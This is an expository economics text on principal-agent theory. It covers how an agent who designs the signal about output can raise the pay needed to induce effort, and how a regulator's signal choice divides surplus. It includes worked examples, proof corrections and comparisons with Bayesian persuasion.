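The principal picks a point, but the agent's signal determines which points are available. These points form the convex hull of the messages' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Proposition 1 in Mahzoon and colleagues shows that every hull the agent can create contains the origin and lies inside the hull for full disclosure.

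Both parts of this description follow from short calculations. Each message's vector is an average of the outputs' vectors, weighted by the probability of each output given the message and the wanted effort, so it lies in their convex hull. The messages' vectors average to zero when weighted by the messages' probabilities under the wanted effort, because the likelihood ratios, weighted the same way, add up to 1 for every effort, as they did in Kim's criterion.

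The origin represents a contract whose expected pay is the same for every effort. An uninformative signal allows only that point, and a more informative one allows points further from it. Suppose the salesperson's reporting system replaces one report in ten, whatever happened, with a random draw that shows a north sale 40% of the time, a south sale 40% of the time and no sale 20% of the time. These are the probabilities under the wanted effort, so every vector shrinks towards the origin by a tenth. The best point becomes (0.405, 0.27), the expected payment rises to about 0.74, and the agent's rent rises from about 0.37 to 0.44. The lenient auditor in the running example works the same way. The high message has an entry of 0.8 under full disclosure. With *r* = 0.375, the auditor in effect replaces three-eighths of all reports with "high", which shrinks the entry to 0.5 and raises the payment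 to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

(The model assumes that every output has a positive probability under every effort, which keeps all the likelihood ratios finite. The running example breaks this assumption, because an agent who works never produces output 0. The direct calculation for that example doesn't depend on the assumption.)

Proposition 1 also shows the converse, that the agent can create any convex set that lies inside the full-disclosure hull, contains the origin and has finitely many corners. The proof assigns one message to each corner. It finds message probabilities that make the corners average to the origin and writes each corner as a weighted average of the outputs' vectors. These weights determine how often each message follows each output. After any output, the probabilities of all the messages must add up to 1.

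The proof has a gap at this last step. It gets the sum of 1 by assuming that the outputs' vectors are linearly independent, but the full set never is, because a weighted sum of the vectors with positive weights is zero. A weaker condition, affine independence, would be enough. It requires that no output's vector is a combination of the others with weights, possibly negative, that add up to 1. This condition fails whenever there are more outputs than efforts. Mahzoon (2023) takes the same step in *Essays on Network Economics*, the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the model.

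A small example shows what goes wrong. An agent who works produces low, middle or high output with probability 1/3 each, while an agent who shirks produces them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The outputs' entries are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Suppose the agent wants the whole interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The proof uses two messages, one at each end, with probability 1/2 each. Only high output can produce the message at 0.5, and high output occurs a third of the time, so the message would have to follow high output with probability 1.5, which is impossible. Neither message would follow middle output.

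The proof can be repaired by sending the corner messages less often and adding a blank message. In the example, each corner message is sent a third of the time and the blank message follows middle output, so the signal fully discloses output. In general, the agent scales down the probabilities of all the corner messages by the same factor, until the total probability of sending a corner message together with any given output is at most the probability of that output. This is always possible because every output has a positive probability under the wanted effort. The blank message gets the remaining probability. Since the corner messages still average to the origin, the blank message must be at the origin too. The set already contains that point, so adding the message doesn't change the set.

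A further correction to the claim is that the origin must lie strictly inside the set, which for a line segment means between its endpoints. In the three-output example, the agent cannot create the interval from 0 to 0.5. If one message is more probable under work than under shirking, another must be less probable, so the interval must also extend below zero. The agent can make the part below zero as short as they like by sending the bad-news message often and the good-news message rarely.

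With these corrections, the design problem becomes a simpler game. The agent chooses a set around the origin, and the principal chooses an effort and a point in that set. The agent seeks the set that makes the principal choose the intended effort at the highest price.

### Why two messages are enough

Mahzoon and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that if some signal implements an effort with a given expected payment, a binary signal implements the same effort with the same expected payment. They use the geometry above, but the result can also be proved directly by treating pay as a lottery.

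Start with any signal that implements the wanted effort, and take the principal's cheapest contract for it. Call the payment after message *s* *w*(*s*), and the largest payment *M*. Now build a new signal. Each time the original signal would send *s*, the new one sends "high" with probability *w*(*s*)/*M* and "low" otherwise. The principal can offer *M* after a high message and nothing after a low one. After each original message the agent would expect

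*M* × *w*(*s*)/*M* = *w*(*s*),

exactly as before. Because the agent is risk-neutral, every effort is worth the same to the agent as it was under the old contract, so the agent still chooses the wanted one. The principal's expected payment hasn't changed either.

The new signal is a garbling of the old one, so by Grossman and Hart's result it cannot make any effort cheaper for the principal to induce. The wanted effort costs the same as before and every other effort costs at least as much, so the principal still chooses the wanted effort. This completes the proof, which doesn't use Proposition 1 and so isn't affected by the gap in it.

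For the salesperson, the cheapest contract under full disclosure pays 1 after a north sale, 2/3 after a south sale and nothing otherwise. The equivalent binary signal sends "high" after every north sale and after two-thirds of south sales, and the bonus is 1. (Mahzoon and colleagues divide by the sum of the payments instead of the largest one. That makes the high message rarer and the bonus larger, with the same expected payment.)

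In the geometric picture, a binary signal is a line segment through the origin. The high message in the example lies at (0.45, 0.30), the point the principal chose before. The low message lies at (−0.9, −0.6), on the other side of the origin. The segment between them lies inside the original triangle. It includes the one point the principal needs to induce the wanted effort but excludes most of the others, including points that might have been useful for inducing a different effort.

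By Proposition 2, an agent searching for the best signal can ignore signals with three or more messages. The agent still has to choose among binary signals, which yield different rents. For example, the salesperson could choose a cruder measure that reports only whether there was a sale. A sale has probability 0.8 if the salesperson covers both regions and 0.5 otherwise, so the bonus must be 0.3/0.3 = 1 and the expected payment is 0.8. The agent's rent rises to 0.5, from 0.367 under full disclosure, and the principal still prefers the wanted effort because it leaves 1.6. The agent is better off because this measure treats the two regions alike. Neglecting the north is the stronger temptation, so the principal would have liked to pay more for north sales and less for south sales.

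The lottery argument depends on risk neutrality. If the salesperson disliked risk, replacing a sure 2/3 with a two-in-three chance of 1 would make the contract less attractive, and the principal would have to pay more or give up on inducing the effort. Babichenko and colleagues need only two messages even for a risk-averse agent, but their model lets the message depend directly on effort, which gives the designer more freedom.

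The number of messages also depends on how many things the principal can vary. In *Coarse Screening* (2026), a seller chooses an allocation and a payment for a buyer with private information. Without limited liability, the allocation determines the payment, and the best signal after each report from the buyer has at most two messages. With limited liability, the seller can vary the payment separately, and the maximum rises to three. In Mahzoon and colleagues' model, the messages affect only pay, so limited liability does not require a third message.

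### How the problem differs from persuasion

The lenient auditor resembles the prosecutor in the leading example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which studies a sender who designs a signal to influence a receiver's decision. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly. The judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A fully revealing investigation leads to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent.

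Like the agent's best signal, the prosecutor's always produces the favourable message in the good case and sometimes produces it in the bad case. In both problems, the designer adds noise until the other side is indifferent. But the prosecutor cares how often the favourable message appears. If the investigation pointed to guilt half as often for both guilty and innocent defendants, the judge would find each such message just as convincing, but the conviction rate would fall to 30%. In the pay problem, a larger bonus makes up for a rarer message.

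Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a signal by the beliefs it leads to and the probability of each one. The only restriction is that the beliefs must average to the receiver's initial belief. The sender's payoff is an average over those beliefs, so their probabilities matter. Mahzoon and colleagues point out that in the pay problem only the list of possible beliefs matters, because it determines the set of points the principal can choose from.

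The pay problem also has no fixed starting belief. Babichenko and colleagues note that in a persuasion model, nature draws the state of the world with known probabilities that the signal cannot change. In a principal-agent model, the agent chooses the effort, and the signal affects that choice through the contract. The agent will choose the intended effort only if no other effort would leave him better off, so the designer has to consider how often each message would appear if he deviated, even though he doesn't deviate in equilibrium.

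In the running example, the agent works, output is 1 and the message is high whether *r* is 0 or 0.375, so the message doesn't reveal the signal's quality. The principal is certain of the output in both cases. But the bonus is 0.5 when *r* is 0 and 0.8 when *r* is 0.375, because an agent who shirked would get a high message 20% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. In a persuasion problem, by contrast, two signals that lead to the same beliefs with the same probabilities are worth the same to the sender.

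*Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) adds hidden effort to a persuasion problem. In its opening example, a school designs a grading policy, a student decides whether to work, and a firm hires the student if the chance that the student is skilled is at least half. A student who works becomes skilled with probability 0.3, one who shirks never does, and working costs the student 0.2. The job is worth 1 to both the student and the school. If the student were certain to work, the school would give the good grade to every skilled student and to three-sevenths of the unskilled ones. But under that policy the student would rather shirk and hope to get the good grade anyway. To keep the student working, the school can give the good grade to at most a third of unskilled students, which lowers the chance of a job from 60% to about 53%.

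Hidden effort therefore makes the school less lenient. In the pay problem, the agent can be lenient because the principal responds to a noisier signal by raising the bonus, which restores the incentive to work. The firm cannot do this, since the job is worth 1 to the student however lenient the grading is. The school can increase leniency only until the student is about to stop making an effort, and at that point the firm still strictly prefers to hire. With a pay contract, the agent can increase leniency until the principal gains nothing from effort.

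The number of messages needed also differs. With *N* possible states, Boleslavsky and Kim report that an optimal signal in ordinary persuasion needs at most *N* messages, and that it may need *N* + 1 when it also has to motivate effort. In the pay problem, two are enough for any number of outputs, because a random merger can preserve the agent's expected pay after every original message, and nothing else depends on the messages. Merging two grades, however, changes what the firm believes about the students who receive them, and may change whom it hires.

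## How much of the surplus the agent can take

The salesperson earns a rent of 0.367 when the principal sees where each sale came from, and 0.5 when the measure reports only whether there was a sale. The rent cannot exceed 0.6, because covering both regions creates a surplus of 2.1 and the principal can always get 1.5 by paying nothing. The rent reaches this limit with a signal that is "high" after every north sale, 73% of south sales and 19% of the cases with no sale. The bonus then has to be about 1.23.

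| Effort | Chance of "high" | Expected pay | Cost | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions | 0.730 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| South only | 0.486 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| North only | 0.568 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The salesperson gets 0.6 whatever they do, so they are willing to cover both regions. The principal keeps 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, which is no more than the free effort would have brought in.

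### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 in Mahzoon and colleagues gives a condition under which the agent can do this in general. Write *c*\* for the cost of the first-best effort and *G* for the expected output it adds compared with the free effort. For the salesperson *G* is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. Now take the vector whose entry for each effort *i* is

*ℓ*ᵢ = (*c*\* − *c*ᵢ)/*G*.

For the salesperson, this target is (0.3/0.9, 0.2/0.9), or about (0.33, 0.22). By the theorem, if the target lies in the hull for full disclosure, the agent can implement the first-best effort and leave the principal with only the free-effort payoff.

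Each entry is one minus a likelihood ratio, so the target fixes how often the high message must appear under each effort. Let *F* = *G* − *c*\*, which is everything the first-best effort adds after its own cost. Then the target requires

chance of "high" under effort *i* = *P* × (*c*ᵢ + *F*)/*G*,

where *P* is the chance of "high" under the first-best effort. The chance rises in a straight line with the cost of effort.

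The proof begins with a binary signal that has this property. One exists whenever the target lies in the hull, because the agent can put the high message at the target and the low message on the opposite side of the origin. Suppose the principal offers a bonus *b*, and let *k* stand for *bP*/*G*. An agent who makes effort *i* has an expected payoff of

*k*(*c*ᵢ + *F*) − *c*ᵢ = *kF* + (*k* − 1)*c*ᵢ.

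The agent picks the least costly effort if *k* is below 1 and the most costly if *k* is above 1. The agent is willing to choose something in between only at *k* = 1, where every effort yields *F*. The least the principal can pay for any costly effort *j* is therefore *c*ⱼ + *F*. Paying after the low message would not help, since that message becomes rarer as the agent takes on more costly effort.

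The principal's profit from effort *j* is expected output minus *c*ⱼ minus *F*, which is the surplus from that effort minus a constant. The first-best effort maximizes the surplus, so it also maximizes this profit. The maximum profit equals the expected output of the free effort, so the principal has no reason to pay nothing instead. The agent collects *F*, the most it can get without pushing the principal below the free-effort payoff.

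The constant appears because the two payoffs always add up to the surplus. If the agent ends up with *F* under every effort, the principal gets the surplus minus *F*. This works like a cost-plus contract, in which the principal reimburses the agent's cost and adds a fixed fee. Under ordinary contracts the rent varies with effort, and the principal may settle for less effort to save on rent, as in the running example when effort cost 0.7. A fixed fee removes that motive because the fee is the same at lower effort.

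The proof assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. A tiny increase in the bonus would break the indifference in favor of the most costly effort. That is enough in the salesperson's case, because the most costly effort is also the first-best. If some wasteful effort costs more than the first-best, the agent would choose the wasteful effort when the bonus rises. The agent then has to adjust the signal so that the high message is slightly more frequent under the first-best effort than the straight line requires, which is possible if the target lies strictly inside the hull.

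### An example with three efforts

Mahzoon and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent who chooses among three efforts and produces an output of 0, 1 or 2. The principal's revenue equals the output.

| Effort | Cost | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Expected output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
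| Top | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 1.35 |

Top effort is the first-best, though only by 0.05. Under full disclosure, the principal does not induce it. To induce middle effort, the principal pays a bonus *b* after output 2, which is three times as likely under middle effort as under low effort. The bonus must satisfy 0.45*b* − 0.1 ≥ 0.15*b*. The smallest such bonus is 1/3, which makes the expected payment 0.15. The principal keeps 1.25 and the agent gets 0.05. At that bonus, top effort would leave the agent with a loss of 0.05, so the agent does not choose it.

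Top effort costs the principal much more to induce, because the contract also has to stop the agent from dropping to middle effort, which would save the agent 0.2. A bonus paid only after output 2 would have to be 2/3, for an expected payment of 0.5. The principal can do slightly better by also paying after output 0, which is twice as probable under top effort as under middle effort and so is good evidence that the agent did not choose middle effort. But output 0 is also 3.5 times as probable under low effort as under top effort, which limits how much the principal can pay for it. The cheapest contract that induces top effort pays about 0.62 after output 2 and 0.29 after output 0. The expected payment is about 0.49 and the principal keeps about 1.16, less than the 1.25 from middle effort.

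When the agent designs the signal, top effort adds *G* = 1.65 − 0.80 = 0.85 to expected output, so the target is (0.3/0.85, 0.2/0.85), or about (0.353, 0.235), which lies inside the hull. Mahzoon and colleagues give a signal that produces this target, which sends "high" with probability 27/83 after output 0, 15/83 after output 1 and 41/83 after output 2. The bonus has to be about 1.98.

| Effort | Chance of "high" | Expected pay | Agent's payoff | Principal's profit |
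|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, with the bonus | 0.278 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.329 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Top | 0.430 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Low, with no pay | – | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

In every row with a bonus, the principal's profit is the surplus minus 0.55. The principal chooses top effort and gets 0.80, while the agent's payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.55. The signal also recovers the 0.05 of surplus lost under full disclosure.

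The measure would be awkward to defend in a negotiation, however, because an agent who produces nothing gets the high message about 33% of the time, while one who produces a single unit gets it only 18% of the time. This happens because output 1 has probability 0.50 under both lower efforts and 0.15 under top effort, so it counts against the agent in both comparisons, whereas output 0 is evidence against middle effort.

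Suppose the parties insist that the chance of a high message must never fall as output rises. The principal then never buys top effort, because however the agent sets the probabilities, it costs at least 0.35 more than middle effort and brings in only 0.25 more. The agent does best by sending "high" after every output of 2 and about 57% of the other outputs. The principal buys middle effort for 0.6 and again keeps 0.80, and the agent gets 0.5. So the agent gets only 0.05 less here under a more natural measure, and the principal gains nothing from it.

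### When output almost reveals effort

When output reveals effort exactly, full disclosure leaves the agent with no rent. But a signal about output is then equivalent to a signal about effort, so the agent can choose the probability of a high message separately for each effort level.

In an invented example, an agent chooses among three efforts that produce outputs of 0, 1 and 2 with certainty, at costs of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The third effort is first-best, with a surplus of 1.2. Under full disclosure, the principal pays the agent 0.8 for an output of 2 and keeps the whole surplus. Suppose the agent instead chooses a signal that reads "high" with probability 0.6 when output is 0, 0.7 when it is 1, and 1 when it is 2. The principal then has to offer a bonus of 2 for a "high" signal to get the third effort, and the agent takes the entire surplus.

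Corollary 1 in Mahzoon and colleagues extends this to output that reveals effort with rare mistakes. There are *m* efforts and as many outputs. Each effort produces its own output with probability 1 − (*m* − 1)*ε* and each of the others with probability *ε*. As *ε* shrinks, the output that belongs to the first-best effort becomes nearly conclusive, and its entry for every other effort approaches 1. Each of the remaining outputs becomes nearly conclusive evidence of its own effort, so one of its entries falls without limit. The hull therefore grows until it contains any given vector whose entries, apart from the zero for the first-best effort itself, are all below 1. The target is such a vector, because the first-best effort adds more output than it costs. (The corollary's inequalities are printed the wrong way round, so that they set a minimum rate of mistakes. The derivation just before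 it uses the equalities given here.)

The mistakes do not have to be very rare. Suppose each wrong output in the invented example has probability 0.1, so that output misrepresents effort one time in five. The third effort is still the first-best, with a surplus of 0.9 compared with 0.3 for the free effort. The agent can send "high" whenever output is 2, about 46% of the time when it is 1, and about 29% of the time when it is 0. The bonus becomes 1.6, and the agent's payoff is 0.6 under each effort. Under full disclosure the agent would get about 0.11.

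### When there are too few outputs

The theorem requires a particular chance of "high" under each effort, but the agent controls only the chance of "high" after each output. With fewer outputs than efforts, the agent usually cannot meet all these requirements at once. In Babichenko and colleagues' model, the message can depend on effort directly, so this problem does not arise.

In the running example, working costs 0.4 and always succeeds, while idling is free and succeeds one time in five. Suppose the agent can also make a half-hearted effort, which costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.6. Working is still the first-best, with a surplus of 0.6 against 0.5 for half-hearted effort. The target requires the high message to be 50% as frequent under idling as under working, and 62.5% as frequent under half-hearted effort. Because there are only two outputs and 0.6 is halfway between 0.2 and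 1, the chance of a high message under half-hearted effort is halfway between its chances under idling and working, whatever signal the agent picks. If the high message is 50% as frequent under idling as under working, it must therefore be 75% as frequent under half-hearted effort, which exceeds the required 62.5%.

That makes half-hearted effort a better bargain for the principal than working. With an auditor who passes 37.5% of failures, half-hearted effort requires a bonus of 0.4 and working requires 1.2. Half-hearted effort remains the better bargain however noisy the signal is. The agent's best signal passes half of the failures, and the principal buys half-hearted effort for an expected payment of 0.4. The agent gets 0.3 and the principal gets 0.2, which is still only the free-effort payoff. But the effort is no longer efficient, so 0.1 of surplus is lost.

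The condition in the theorem is sufficient but not necessary. If half-hearted effort succeeds only 30% of the time, the target still cannot be reached, but the old signal that passes 37.5% of failures gets the agent the full 0.4. At the bonus of 0.8, half-hearted effort is worth less to the agent than either idling or working, and any bonus large enough to make it better than idling would make working better still. Neither side would want half-hearted effort, so the agent does not need to be indifferent between it and the alternatives.

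### Effort on a continuous scale

Mahzoon and colleagues also study a version in which effort and output can each be any number between 0 and 1. The signal is again binary. Let *p*(*e*) be the chance of a high message at effort *e*, and let a prime mark the rate at which something changes with effort. At the agent's preferred effort, a little more work should add as much to expected pay as it adds to cost. The bonus *b* therefore satisfies *b* × *p*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), and

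expected payment = *c*′(*e*) × *p*(*e*)/*p*′(*e*).

This calculation uses the first-order approach, Holmström's shortcut of checking only whether the agent would gain from small changes in effort. An effort level can pass this test even when the agent would be better off with a very different one, such as no effort.

Rogerson (1985) called the first-order approach "generally invalid" in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* and gave two conditions that make it valid. First, higher output must always be better evidence of higher effort. Second, the chance of falling short of any given output must decline with effort at a diminishing rate. The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. According to LiCalzi and Spaeter, in *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, economists knew of only one nontrivial distribution that satisfied both until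 their note added two families.

Limited liability makes the problem worse. In *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, Azevedo and Wolff (2025) explain that when the agent has poor outside options, the principal offers a contract that pays nothing until output gets fairly close to the intended level. The agent may then prefer to give up. In their leading example, output is normally distributed around effort with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent is risk-averse and has $50,000 in savings. The first-order approach fails when the agent's outside option is equivalent to a wage of −$1,000, but it holds at every positive wage they plot. Their theorem shows that it holds whenever the outside option is good enough and the agent is at least moderately risk-averse. The theorem does not cover the case in Mahzoon and colleagues' model where the agent chooses the signal,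 because that agent is risk-neutral and has an outside option of zero. Mahzoon and colleagues assume that the approach is valid, both for the agent's choice of effort and for the principal's.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Proposition 3 in Mahzoon and colleagues states that, with a continuum of outputs, the agent's best binary signal sends "high" either after every output above a single cut-off or after every output between two cut-offs. This is much simpler than a binary signal could be, since one could send "high" with a different probability after each output.

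The argument uses the score of an output, which is the rate at which its probability grows with effort, divided by that probability. A high score means the output is good evidence of extra work. Assumption 2 in the paper requires that the score rise or fall steadily with output and that its rate of change with effort be a convex function of the score itself. Power distributions, in which the chance of an output below *x* is *x* raised to the power *e*, satisfy both conditions. Their score is 1/*e* + ln *x*, and it changes with effort at the rate −1/*e*² for every output, which is convex because it is a constant function of the score.

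Suppose the agent slightly raises the chance of a high message after one particular output *x*. This changes the price of the effort the principal is buying, and it also changes how much effort the principal wants to buy. Mahzoon and colleagues show that the combined effect on the agent's payoff has the same sign as

*A*₁ − *A*₂*s* + *A*₃(*s*² + *s*′),

where *s* is the score of that output, *s*′ is its rate of change with effort, and the three coefficients are the same for every output. If the expression is positive, the agent should send "high" every time. If it is negative, the agent should never do so. Assumption 2 makes the bracket convex in the score, so the whole expression is a convex or a concave function of the score, depending on the sign of *A*₃. Such a function crosses zero at most twice, which gives at most two cut-offs.

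The proof never establishes the sign of *A*₃, but the shape of the signal depends on it. If *A*₃ is negative, the expression can be positive only in the middle, which gives the band in the proposition. If *A*₃ is positive, the expression can be positive at both ends. The agent would then want to send "high" after the best and worst outputs, a pattern the proposition leaves out.

### A single cut-off gains the agent little

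In Mahzoon and colleagues' second example, effort *e* costs *e*²/2, and the chance of an output below *x* is *x* to the power 3*e*. An agent who makes no effort is certain to produce nothing. Expected output is 3*e*/(3*e* + 1), which rises steeply at first and then levels off as effort increases.

At the first-best effort, the extra output equals the extra cost, so 3/(3*e* + 1)² = *e*. The paper gives the solution as 0.4708, but solving the equation gives about 0.491. The surplus at that effort is about 0.475, and since the free effort produces nothing, this is the most the agent could get.

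The paper's solution is a cut-off at 0.45, and the principal responds by implementing an effort of 0.2725. The high message then appears about 48% of the time, and the bonus is about 0.219. The expected payment, which the paper calls the wage, is 0.1048. The principal's profit is 0.345 and the agent's payoff is 0.0677. The first-order approach is valid here because the distribution meets both of Rogerson's conditions and the payment under a cut-off never falls as output rises.

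Full disclosure would be nearly as good for the agent as the cut-off. The principal would then pay only for outputs very close to 1, since those have the highest score. A narrower range with a larger bonus is always slightly cheaper, so there is no exact optimum, but the expected payment approaches *e*². In the limit, the principal asks for an effort of about 0.353, keeps about 0.390 and leaves the agent about 0.062. The cut-off gives the agent about 0.005 more than full disclosure does, and the principal about 0.045 less.

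The cut-off falls so far short of the theorem's result because it makes the first units of effort very cheap. An idle agent never gets the high message, so a small bonus gets a little work, and for small efforts the expected payment is close to *e*². Output at first rises three times as fast as effort, so the principal can always buy a modest effort at a large profit. If the agent tries to raise the price of further effort by lowering the cut-off, the principal buys less of it. The theorem's target requires a signal that gives an idle agent the high message about 80% as often as an agent who makes the first-best effort, so that even a little effort is expensive.

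A signal can come much closer to that target if it is also "high" after some poor outputs. At the 0.45 cut-off, the agent's rent grows as the principal asks for more effort, which makes *A*₃ positive, so the agent would gain by also sending "high" after some of the very lowest outputs. But if the signal were always "high" after those outputs, an idle agent, who produces the lowest output for certain, would collect the bonus without working. The first-order approach overlooks this kind of deviation because it is far from the intended effort. Sending "high" after those outputs with only a small probability avoids the problem.

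One signal always sends "high" after outputs of at least 0.95, sends it 7% of the time after outputs of 0.5 or less, and otherwise sends "low". The principal's best response is a bonus of about 4.44, which implements an effort of about 0.316. The agent gets about 0.322, nearly five times as much as with the cut-off. Idling at the same bonus would yield 0.311, so the agent prefers to work. A more extreme version always sends "high" after outputs of at least 0.99 and sends it 1.7% of the time after outputs of 0.56 or less.

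| Signal | Effort | Principal | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure (limit) | 0.353 | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.452 |
| Cut-off at 0.45 | 0.273 | 0.345 | 0.068 | 0.413 |
| "High" at both ends | 0.316 | 0.115 | 0.322 | 0.437 |
| "High" at both ends, more extreme | 0.327 | 0.010 | 0.431 | 0.442 |

The 0.45 cut-off is therefore the best single cut-off but not the agent's best signal. With the most extreme signal in the table, the agent gets about nine-tenths of the available surplus of 0.475, although effort remains well below the first-best.

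These gains depend on very large, rare bonuses. Output never exceeds 1 in this example, yet the principal has to promise a bonus of 4.44 under the milder signal and about 25 under the other, where the high message appears only 2% of the time. A principal who could pay no more than the agent produced could not offer either contract.

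## Every division of surplus that some signal supports

An agent who can only garble output sometimes cannot reach the best payoff, because output may reveal too little about effort. Babichenko and colleagues remove this limit by letting the signal depend directly on effort. A third party, such as a regulator, chooses the signal, and the principal then offers the contract that is best for the principal. The paper works out every pair of payoffs that the regulator can bring about. The agent and the principal would choose different pairs if they designed the signal themselves.

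### The limits on each side's payoff

The paper calls each effort level an action and the expected output from it the principal's income. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Income | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The agent can also take a default action that costs nothing and produces no income. The principal pays nothing after this action, so taking it amounts to turning down the job. For every other action, the regulator chooses the probability of each message. The regulator controls only what the principal learns and, unlike an agent who designs the production technology, cannot change incomes or costs.

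Whatever signal the regulator chooses, the agent can get zero by turning down the job, and the principal can get zero by paying nothing. The principal can do better, even if the messages are pure noise, by offering a flat payment of 1 after every message. The agent then receives 1 for any action other than the default, so the agent takes the cheapest one, action 1, and breaks even. The principal keeps the whole surplus from action 1, which is 1 in the example.

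Babichenko and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that there are no other limits when the agent is risk-neutral. Take any action and divide its surplus between the two sides. Some signal produces that division if and only if the agent gets at least zero and the principal gets at least the larger of zero and the surplus from the cheapest action. (If several actions tie for cheapest, action 1 is the one with the highest income.)

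### The signal that produces a given division

To prove the theorem, take an action *a* with cost *c*ₐ, and an expected payment *s* that covers this cost and leaves the principal at least the minimum. Write *c*₁ for the cost of action 1. The regulator sends "high" for certain after action *a* and after every more costly action. After all the other actions except the default, the regulator sends "high" with probability

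*p* = 1 − (*c*ₐ − *c*₁)/*s*.

Under this signal, the agent will choose action *a*, action 1 or the default, whatever the contract. Any action more costly than *a* earns the same expected pay as *a*, and each remaining action earns the same expected pay as action 1, which costs no more.

Suppose the principal pays a bonus *b* after a high message. The agent prefers action *a* to action 1, or is indifferent, if

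*b* − *c*ₐ ≥ *pb* − *c*₁, which gives *b* ≥ (*c*ₐ − *c*₁)/(1 − *p*) = *s*.

Paying after a low message would not help, because only action 1 can lead to one. The cheapest way to get action *a* is therefore a bonus of *s*. The agent then gets *s* − *c*ₐ from both actions. This is at least zero, so the agent accepts the job. Being indifferent between the actions, the agent takes the one the principal prefers, which is *a* because its surplus is at least as large as that of action 1.

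The principal also has no better contract. Getting action 1 requires paying the agent at least *c*₁, which leaves the principal at most the surplus from action 1, and the default action leaves zero. The bonus *s* was chosen to leave the principal at least as much as either, so the principal offers it and the regulator gets the intended division.

In the example, the principal must get at least 1. The following signals produce the extreme divisions for each action, and an equal division for action 3.

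| Action | Chance of "high" after cheaper actions | Bonus | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The principal's best division gives the principal 6 and the agent 0, while the agent's best division gives the principal 1 and the agent 5. Both use the first-best action, action 3, so either side would choose an efficient signal if it were in charge. The regulator can also cause waste by choosing a signal for action 2. These signals send "high" after action 3 as well, so the principal cannot reward the extra work and the surplus is only 4.

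A principal who saw the action directly would also pay 4 for action 3 and keep 6, so some noise does the principal no harm here. When the chance of a high message after cheaper actions is below 1/4, a bonus of less than 4 would stop the agent from switching to action 1, but the agent would turn down the job because the bonus wouldn't cover the cost of action 3. The principal therefore still pays 4. Above 1/4, the principal has to pay more than 4 to prevent the switch, and the agent earns a rent. The rent rises to 5 when the chance is 2/3. With any more noise, the principal would switch to the flat payment of 1, and the agent would earn no rent.

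The signal is simpler than the one in Mahzoon and colleagues' theorem, where the chance of a high message rises linearly with the cost of effort. Two probabilities are enough here because the regulator can make intermediate actions look exactly like action 1. Costlier actions are never less likely to produce a high message, so, as Babichenko and colleagues point out, requiring this property rules out nothing that another signal could achieve. A similar requirement did make the agent worse off in the example where output could be 0, 1 or 2, because the signal there could depend only on output.

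The principal's minimum of 1 depends on the principal being able to tell whether the agent has taken the job. Suppose the agent can accept the job and then do nothing, at no cost and with no income for the principal. A flat payment would then produce only idling, the least costly action, so the principal's minimum falls to zero. The regulator can now send "high" after action 3 and 60% of the time after anything less. The principal has to pay a bonus of 10, and the agent takes the entire surplus of 6.

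### Choosing among the divisions

Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party*, ask which pair of payoffs in this set a social planner should choose. Their example of a planner is a board of directors between shareholders and managers. The planner first picks the best pair by some measure of welfare, then uses Babichenko and colleagues' binary signal to achieve it.

With a risk-neutral agent, a planner who maximizes the sum of the payoffs only needs the agent to take action 3, and accepts any division of the surplus of 6. A planner who maximizes the product of the payoffs, or the smaller of the two, chooses 3 for each side. If action 1 brought in 5 instead of 2, the principal's minimum would be 4, so an equal division would be impossible. Maximizing either the product or the smaller payoff would then give 4 to the principal and 2 to the agent.

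Lin and Zhang also consider a planner who cares only about how equal the payoffs are. This planner is indifferent between action 2, which gives each side 2, and action 3, which gives each side 3, and so has no reason to avoid the waste under action 2.

### When the agent dislikes risk

Suppose the agent values a payment *t* at *v*(*t*), which rises with *t* at a diminishing rate. The cheapest way to compensate the agent for a cost *c* is then a sure payment that the agent values at *c*. Babichenko and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that the limits keep the same form. The agent gets at least zero, and the principal gets at least the larger of zero and the income from action 1 minus the sure payment that covers its cost.

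The payoffs no longer have to add up to the surplus from some action. If action *a* brings in *r*ₐ and the principal gets *x*, the expected payment is *r*ₐ − *x*. The agent's payoff is at most *v*(*r*ₐ − *x*) − *c*ₐ, the value of a sure payment of that size minus the cost of effort. A risky payment with the same average is worth less to the agent. Since the regulator can choose how much risk the contract must contain, the agent's payoff can take any value between zero and this maximum.

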